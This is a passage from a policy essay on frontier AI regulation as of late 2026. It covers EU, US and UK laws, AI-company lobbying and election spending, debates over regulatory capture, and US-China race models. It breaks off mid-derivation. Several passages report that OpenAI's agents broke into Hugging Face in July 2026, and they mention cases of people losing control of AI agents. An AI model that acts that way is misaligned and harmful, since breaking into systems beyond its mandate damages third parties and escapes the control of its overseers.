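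The American centre is an office in the Commerce Department that works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A draft law of June 2026 would have given it a legal basis and the $300 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, or about 0.14 per cent of what Anthropic alone has committed to pay over 12 months, mostly for computing. The centre doesn't need to match the companies' budgets, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it has to hire from the same small pool of experts.

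The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to fix problems and issue fines. The EU can also restrict access to a model (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the office's evaluation unit has 36 people to cover every frontier developer that sells in Europe (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports them (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*).

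Ministers who lack technical knowledge may also struggle to explain their own laws. Miller recounts in *Cyber security* that, during a Commons debate in late November 2026, the MP Chi Onwurah asked a minister for an example of what a new clause on AI incidents would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

### When is there enough evidence to act?

Even a well-informed government faces a choice between acting too early and acting too late, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma." *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used an earlier statement of this dilemma to frame the state's options.

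An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better than acting now. Suppose a safety law costs society $10 billion, there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and if it is real the law prevents $100 billion of harm. Passing the law now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or $10 billion on average. Now suppose the government waits a year, learns for certain whether the danger is real, and passes the law only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.2 × (100 − 10), or $18 billion on average, as long as the harm doesn't occur during that year. Acting now is better if a real danger would have more than a 44% chance of causing the harm within the year.

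Waiting can be the right choice, but only if the government learns something from it. Otherwise, it faces the same decision a year later and has run the risk of disaster in the meantime.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that calls for more evidence have often served to delay regulation, for example of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They conclude that the first AI rules should produce evidence. They set out 15 goals for such rules and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States could all do substantially more.

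Their proposal avoids much of the dilemma, because a mistaken reporting rule does limited damage. A company that reports incidents nobody needed to know about has wasted some staff time, but it can still sell its product. But reports alone don't stop a dangerous model, so a government still needs a way to act on them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways to act before harm occurs. A government or company can decide in advance which evidence will trigger which safeguard, or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The first approach is weak because whoever sets a trigger can also change it, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed when they rewrote their safety frameworks. The second makes the developer, who knows the most about the model, responsible for resolving uncertainty about its safety.

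### What the law required by December 2026

The table covers the main frontier AI laws and the EU's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions. The dates and fines for the EU's rules on general-purpose models are from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| Law | Main duties | When it binds | Maximum penalty |
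|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Document every model; for the most advanced, address risks of large-scale harm | August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | Manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | The same |
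| **California** | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **US federal draft of June 2026** | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, admit auditors every six months | Not law | $1 million per violation per day |
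| **United Kingdom** | No frontier AI law | | |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $69 billion a year, so a fine of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion. A $1 million fine for a single violation of California's law would be trivial, because the company takes in that much in less than eight minutes. The law may still work through publicity and the threat of fines for repeated violations.

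#### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. For the last of those years, the Act's duties on those developers already applied, but the Commission had no power to enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

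The AI Office moved quickly once it had the power. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked about security, independent testing and how developers monitor models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

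A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. The same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The Commission had opened an investigation into X in January after Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced such images. European legislators gave companies more time to comply with rules on harms that are often hard to trace, but acted within months on a harm with identifiable victims. The ban was also much cheaper for most companies to obey, so the visibility of the harm probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

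#### The United States

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed a draft bill in June. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at risk (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In return, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models.

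The draft covered so many subjects that it would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He and Trahan introduced the safety rules on 23 July in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

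The FRONTIER Act covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan's party takes control of both houses in January.

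Congress has also refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. The White House has tried to restrain the states anyway, and a presidential order in December 2025 set up a team of federal lawyers to challenge their AI laws in court. Two months later the White House told Utah's Senate that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). At the federal level, the administration has so far preferred a voluntary agreement with the companies.

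State legislatures have been faster. Trahan's office lists Illinois, along with California and New York, as a state whose frontier safety law a federal act would take over. California passed its law well before the break-ins of 2026, which weakens the claim that democratic governments can't act before a disaster. But that law mainly requires companies to publish and report information, and it doesn't give the state power to license new models.

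#### The United Kingdom

The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by early December 2026. The Commons business committee wants one in the next session of Parliament. The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to inspect models or halt unsafe development. It also wants a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, so that the scientists who assess a risk don't have to decide how much of it the public should accept.

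British ministers can't easily say they thought the danger was small, because in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a major cyberattack on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". He promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes them both.

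A week later the government proposed an amendment on AI incidents to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government will set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. People who have read the clause disagree about its reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, of the security company HelmGuard, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident in which people lose control of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary, although they provide the evidence that governments say they need with the least harm.

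The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took personal charge of AI risks only after a cyberattack on the welfare ministry and a letter from the AI Security Institute. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, credited him for changing his mind but thought the delay reflected poorly on him. Even then, his focus was mainly international. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* announces a cabinet committee and a push for countries to agree on four "guardrails".

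### Was it wise to wait?

Defenders of delay argue that early rules would have covered the wrong things, and the companies' own record supports this argument. Anthropic replaced tests it had specified only a year earlier, which a legislature would have found harder to do.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the best example of an early law that did not last. It mainly aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, and it required companies to assess those systems for risk. The legislature postponed it, xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mostly on notifying people. No court had yet ruled on the challenges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the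 new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado's experience fits neither side's argument well. Legislators abandoned the original approach within two years, as defenders of delay would predict. But the main duties never came into force, so nobody found out whether they would have reduced discrimination. The law may have failed because it was badly designed or because powerful opponents wanted it gone. It also did not become entrenched. The state replaced it quickly, though companies lost whatever they had spent preparing to comply.

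The EU's rules for the most advanced models have remained much more relevant. Legislators settled them in 2023 and 2024, and they require developers to address dangers including "loss of control" and "cyber offence". Both occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Soares calls the incident a real-world example of the type of risk the Act was designed to address.

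The rules were written with this danger in mind but didn't prevent it. OpenAI had signed the voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the law, and its legal duties had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until a few weeks after the attack. The law also deals mainly with products on the market, so it may not fully cover an unreleased model. The Commons committee had this sort of gap in mind when it said that safeguards must also apply during development.

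The AI Act also shows how delay can improve a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, because it sorted AI systems by their use. If Europe had passed it unchanged, the law would have missed the technology that now causes the most concern. Three years of debate improved the proposal, but the next two years, between adoption and the start of enforcement, left the public relying on duties that nobody could enforce, although they gave companies and officials time to prepare.

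Colorado prescribed procedures for particular uses of AI, while the EU named the outcomes it feared and left the methods to a code that is easier to revise. The difference is suggestive, though two laws can't establish a general rule. Even a crude technical measure can last if it is used only to determine who has to report. For example, the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations first appeared in a 2023 presidential order.

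Legislators can also limit the damage from a mistaken rule by giving it an expiry date. The audit and disclosure duties in the June draft would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. But the draft would have stopped the states from responding to new risks for those three years, and Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the failed Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The risk of regulating the wrong thing is a good reason to keep early rules narrow, temporary and focused on gathering evidence, but a much weaker reason to have no rules or to pass rules and leave them unenforced.

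## Does the industry shape the rules meant to restrain it?

A government that wants to regulate frontier AI companies has to learn about the technology largely from them, because few other people know how the newest models work. These companies also have money, famous executives and firm views on what the rules should be.

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says that capture requires both a policy that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. By this definition, failed lobbying is not capture, and neither is a good rule that happens to suit a company. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was good for DuPont's business but also protected the ozone layer.

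Safety advocates accuse AI companies of weakening or blocking rules to move faster. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, makes the opposite accusation against Anthropic, saying it wants strict rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to obey them.

Other industries have both blocked regulation and benefited from it. Banks fought off the regulation of derivatives before 2008. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that takes Sacks's side, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (Malone, 2026) cites the big Chicago meatpackers, which supported federal inspection because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they got taxpayers to keep paying for it, while smaller competitors had to comply too.

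### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which participants named each channel as important.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
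|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often in private | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Funding and computing power influence what academics study | 10 |
| **Information management** | Companies withhold information or share only flattering examples | 9 |
| **Status** | Officials defer to executives' expertise or fame | 7 |
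| **Media capture** | Companies influence the press, which influences officials | 7 |
| **Donations and gifts** | Companies fund campaigns or offer prestige | 4 |

The industry's control of information strengthens its other channels of influence. A former congressional staffer compared debating AI companies on technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Companies can also shape the law through their voluntary safety policies, because legislators who copy those policies may require only what companies were already willing to do.

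The experts disagreed about how much it matters when people move between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft, and Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI safety institute as prime minister, later became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. But such moves don't always make a company less cautious. Paul Christiano led safety work at the American government's AI institute before he joined OpenAI's board and called for a pause.

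Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

These interviews record opinions about influence but don't measure it, and they predate most of the money and all the American frontier AI laws. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed and see the companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. Wei and colleagues warn that it can be premature to call a policy "captured" while legislators are still debating it.

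### How much do the companies spend?

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The figures below for July to September 2026 come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The nine-month totals for Anthropic and OpenAI are those figures plus the half-year figures in Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

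| Company | July to September 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | $2.15 million | $6.04 million |
| **Anthropic** | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| **OpenAI** | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all set quarterly records for US lobbying spending. In the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, Anthropic spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). But Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

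The lobbying totals also cover subjects with little connection to catastrophic risk, such as copyright and 6G networks. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a lobbying filing doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, or whether it got what it wanted.

Election spending was much larger. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides on AI. The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which used official filings. The other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied on Public First's own figure for what it spent.

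| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| **Major donors** | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| **Raised** | $125 million | $80 million |
| **Spent on the midterms** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

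Leading the Future's better win rate is weak evidence of its influence, since it backed many candidates in safe seats. The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

A defeat like that could frighten other legislators, but voters' hostility to AI seems to have weakened the threat. By late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation). Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics,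 according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi).

Public First also helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law. Wiener had proposed tougher rules before Anthropic had any such money in politics, and Anthropic had asked him to soften them, so this support is weaker evidence than it might seem that Anthropic is buying friendly regulators.

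### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first attempt was a 2024 bill, SB 1047. That July, Anthropic told him it would support the bill if he amended it. The company asked him to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the state from penalising developers before they had caused any harm.

In August Wiener removed the agency from the bill and limited the penalties that could be imposed before harm occurred. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

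Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. That sounds like an argument for a broader law. But SB 53, the bill by Wiener that Newsom signed a year later, also focused on the biggest developers and demanded much less of them:

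| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | Developers may not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| **Shutdown** | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Penalties** | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

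Industry pressure was not the only reason for the change. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* emphasised transparency, which became the core of SB 53, but it also favoured outside assessment. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement shortly before the final vote. It is unclear who persuaded them, though tech companies had opposed audits in other bills as too burdensome.

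Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, saying that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington", as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state law if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with federal testers. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) concluded that every American frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. It also found that all but Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws even without an adequate federal replacement.

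New York's law followed a similar course. The legislature passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the fines by 90% and brought the text much closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone, who regards this as an attempt at regulatory capture. The timing also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI changed its position because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

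### Lobbying over the EU's rules

In 2022, while the EU was debating the AI Act, OpenAI lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. After ChatGPT made these models famous, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead.

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently brought up the French AI company Mistral. Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticized the tech industry, helped found the company and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Other interviewees described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold for the strictest duties. In 2023, 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings about AI were with industry.

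The companies got only part of what they wanted. The final Act makes some allowance for open-source developers, unless their models are among the most advanced. Its strictest duties start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, so they cover more models. National pride may have helped Mistral as much as its lobbying did, since French ministers wanted a European rival to OpenAI.

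The companies then had a second chance to influence the rules, because the Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants. Developers also had their own workshops with the people leading the drafting, and campaigners complained that civil society had no comparable access. During the process, the drafters moved large-scale discrimination to an optional list of risks, when previously every developer of the most advanced models had to assess it.

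That change made compliance easier, but it also focused the code on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers most. Whether it left the public worse off depends on which harms one thinks matter more. The code also didn't satisfy every developer, as Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

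Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for compulsory audits and other federal rules, and Sacks repeated the charge. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his objection that these requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

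Fixed costs favour large companies. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is about 0.03% of Anthropic's current annual revenue, but 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it could bankrupt a startup.

But the main proposals exempt startups. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget tops $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, the rival bill in the House, would apply its most demanding assessments only to companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Meta, which Townhall calls the most exposed competitor, made more than $60 billion in profit last year and can easily afford an audit.

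The drawback of these exemptions is that a small model can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter it. If legislators lower the thresholds to cover such models, Sacks's objection becomes much stronger.

Rules can also hold back newcomers without charging them directly. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx worries that a growing company might run out of money while waiting for an assessor because too few are qualified. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal watchdog report on the assessor market every year, but this wouldn't increase the number of assessors.

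Sacks also asked why Anthropic and OpenAI need a law at all. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote, "You guys are the frontier," and told them to go ahead and slow down. He is right that each company could do more alone, but they are each other's closest rivals, and a private agreement between them to slow down could break competition law.

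His accusation deserves the same scrutiny as the companies' proposals. Wei and colleagues doubt that some warnings about capture are sincere, particularly those from businesses that benefit from them. They cite as an example Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later funded Leading the Future.

### Capture or sincere agreement?

We can't tell why a company supports a rule from its support alone. If the support is sincere, the company should accept rules that hurt its own business and ask for the same things in private as in public. People with no stake in the company should also find the rules sensible.

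By these tests, the case that Anthropic mainly wants to shut out rivals is weak so far. Experts overwhelmingly backed outside audits in GovAI's 2023 survey, three years before Amodei's essays. Amodei also wrote in November, in a passage thezvi quotes, that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from liability. A company that wanted only to protect its position would more likely have asked for that protection. The case would be much stronger if Anthropic lobbied to extend expensive duties to small developers that pose little danger.

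There is better evidence that companies weaken rules. Anthropic asked for specific changes to SB 1047 and got several of them. Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, and the law California later passed left out its compulsory audits and its ban on dangerous releases. This doesn't prove regulatory capture. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, so Newsom might have vetoed it even without corporate lobbying. A modest law may also protect the public better than a strong bill that never passes.

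In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. It would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could have acted, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. AI companies could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Some American financial regulators had a similar conflict of interest before 2008.

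The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic had said states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the draft bill's limits on shutdowns, because the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accused the company's policy team of putting business interests ahead of safety. But the same post quotes Bullock, who noted that even someone who takes safety seriously might not trust a hostile president with the power to shut down models.

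Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the damage threshold came from California law and that the draft went further in some ways, for example by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. He promised clearer protection for state powers. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Congressional staff will be able to check whether Anthropic's next draft keeps Cimino's promise, but the public may not see that draft unless it leaks too.

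## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out restraint?

A government can force its own companies to slow down together, but it can't force companies in other countries. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead", and President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

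This is the replaceability argument applied to countries. If the United States slows down, China will build the same dangerous technology anyway and will have the power that comes with it. Chinese officials can say the same about the United States. The argument assumes that:

1. China is racing for AGI.
2. The American lead is so short that slowing down would lose it.
3. The country that gets there first gains a decisive advantage.
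4. Neither country could check whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down.

If the United States and China could each verify that the other was slowing down, they could slow down together even if everything else on the list were true. If China isn't racing, or is far behind, the United States could slow down somewhat on its own.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Chinese policy documents put more emphasis on using AI than on reaching AGI. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for more attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. But the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly sets targets for adoption, including more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

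Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had promised that February to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu later said it would spend more. Anthropic alone has committed to pay more than $53 billion over 12 months, mostly for computing.

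Some Chinese companies are racing for AGI with less money than their American rivals, and there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has made AGI its overriding goal. However, secret programmes might exist, and the government could direct these companies to race if it wanted to.

Some researchers think that talk of a race helps create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was weak and that American claims of such a race could become self-fulfilling.

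The United States likewise hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Edward Teller, one of the physicists on the project, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. Germany turned out to be far from a bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein as saying afterwards that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

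Those who see real strategic competition reply that a country can be a threat without aiming for AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This is a good reason to take Chinese military AI seriously, but it doesn't show that China would keep racing towards superintelligence if the United States stopped.

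American companies also benefit from the argument that rivalry with China rules out restraint. In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. The argument may still be right, but officials who hear it from companies should ask for independent evidence.

### How long is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap looks smaller on a leaderboard based on users' preferences, where the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. But users mostly ask everyday questions, which are a poor test of the abilities that matter most in a race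 for AGI.

Some Chinese developers doubt that they can take the lead soon. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a 20% or lower chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

A seven-month lead leaves room for some caution. The longest wait Amodei recommends before using a new model to help improve later ones is 90 days, which would use up about three of the seven months. Two such waits would leave about one month if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

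Rivalry between the United States and China might not rule out restraint. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. If Chinese developers do depend on copying American models, slower progress in the United States would slow them down too.

Trump also said in November that the United States was leading "by a lot". If he is right, the country can give up some of its lead to work on safety. If he is wrong and the lead is very short, there is much less reason for the United States to hold back alone and more reason to seek an agreement with China.

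### Does coming second mean defeat?

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this didn't stop the Soviet Union from becoming a rival superpower. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have gained lasting power from major technologies more by spreading them through their economies than by inventing them first. If he is right, China's focus on adoption may be a bigger challenge to the United States than a race for AGI.

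Self-improving AI might still turn a small lead into a permanent one, but winning is worth much less if the winner may lose control of the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose either to pause completely or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simpler version of this choice shows why the size of the danger matters. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, a rival's victory costs it 1, and a catastrophe costs it 10. If either country races, the chance of catastrophe is 15%, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average payoff to one country:

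| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Own country pauses** | 0 | −2.35 |
| **Own country races** | −0.65 | −1.5 |

Each country wants to race if its rival races, but wants to pause if its rival pauses. Neither would gain by breaking an agreement to pause, so the two countries mainly need to trust each other.

That changes if leaders think a catastrophe is less bad or less likely. At a 15% risk, a country prefers to race alone if it considers a catastrophe less than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect this threshold. A leader who dreads a Chinese victory has more reason to race if China is racing, but not if China has verifiably stopped.

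### When does it help to know more about a rival?

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the two-team race model to countries by adding luck. A state's performance, *k*, is still its capability minus its safety level, *s*, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. The first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

*m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, both states are equally likely to win, regardless of performance. If *m* is very large, the state that performs better almost always wins.

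Take the most hostile case, in which a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and call a state's chance of winning *P*. Its technology works with probability *s*, so its expected payoff is *s* × *P*. Cutting safety slightly raises *P* at a rate of *mP*(1 − *P*). The state stops cutting when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

*s* × *mP*(1 − *P*) = *P*, which simplifies to *s* = 1 / (*m*(1 − *P*)).

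Two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of winning, so they choose a safety level of 2/*m*, or 1 if that is lower. With *m* = 10, this is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Solving the same equation for both states at once gives the risk when they are unequal and know it:

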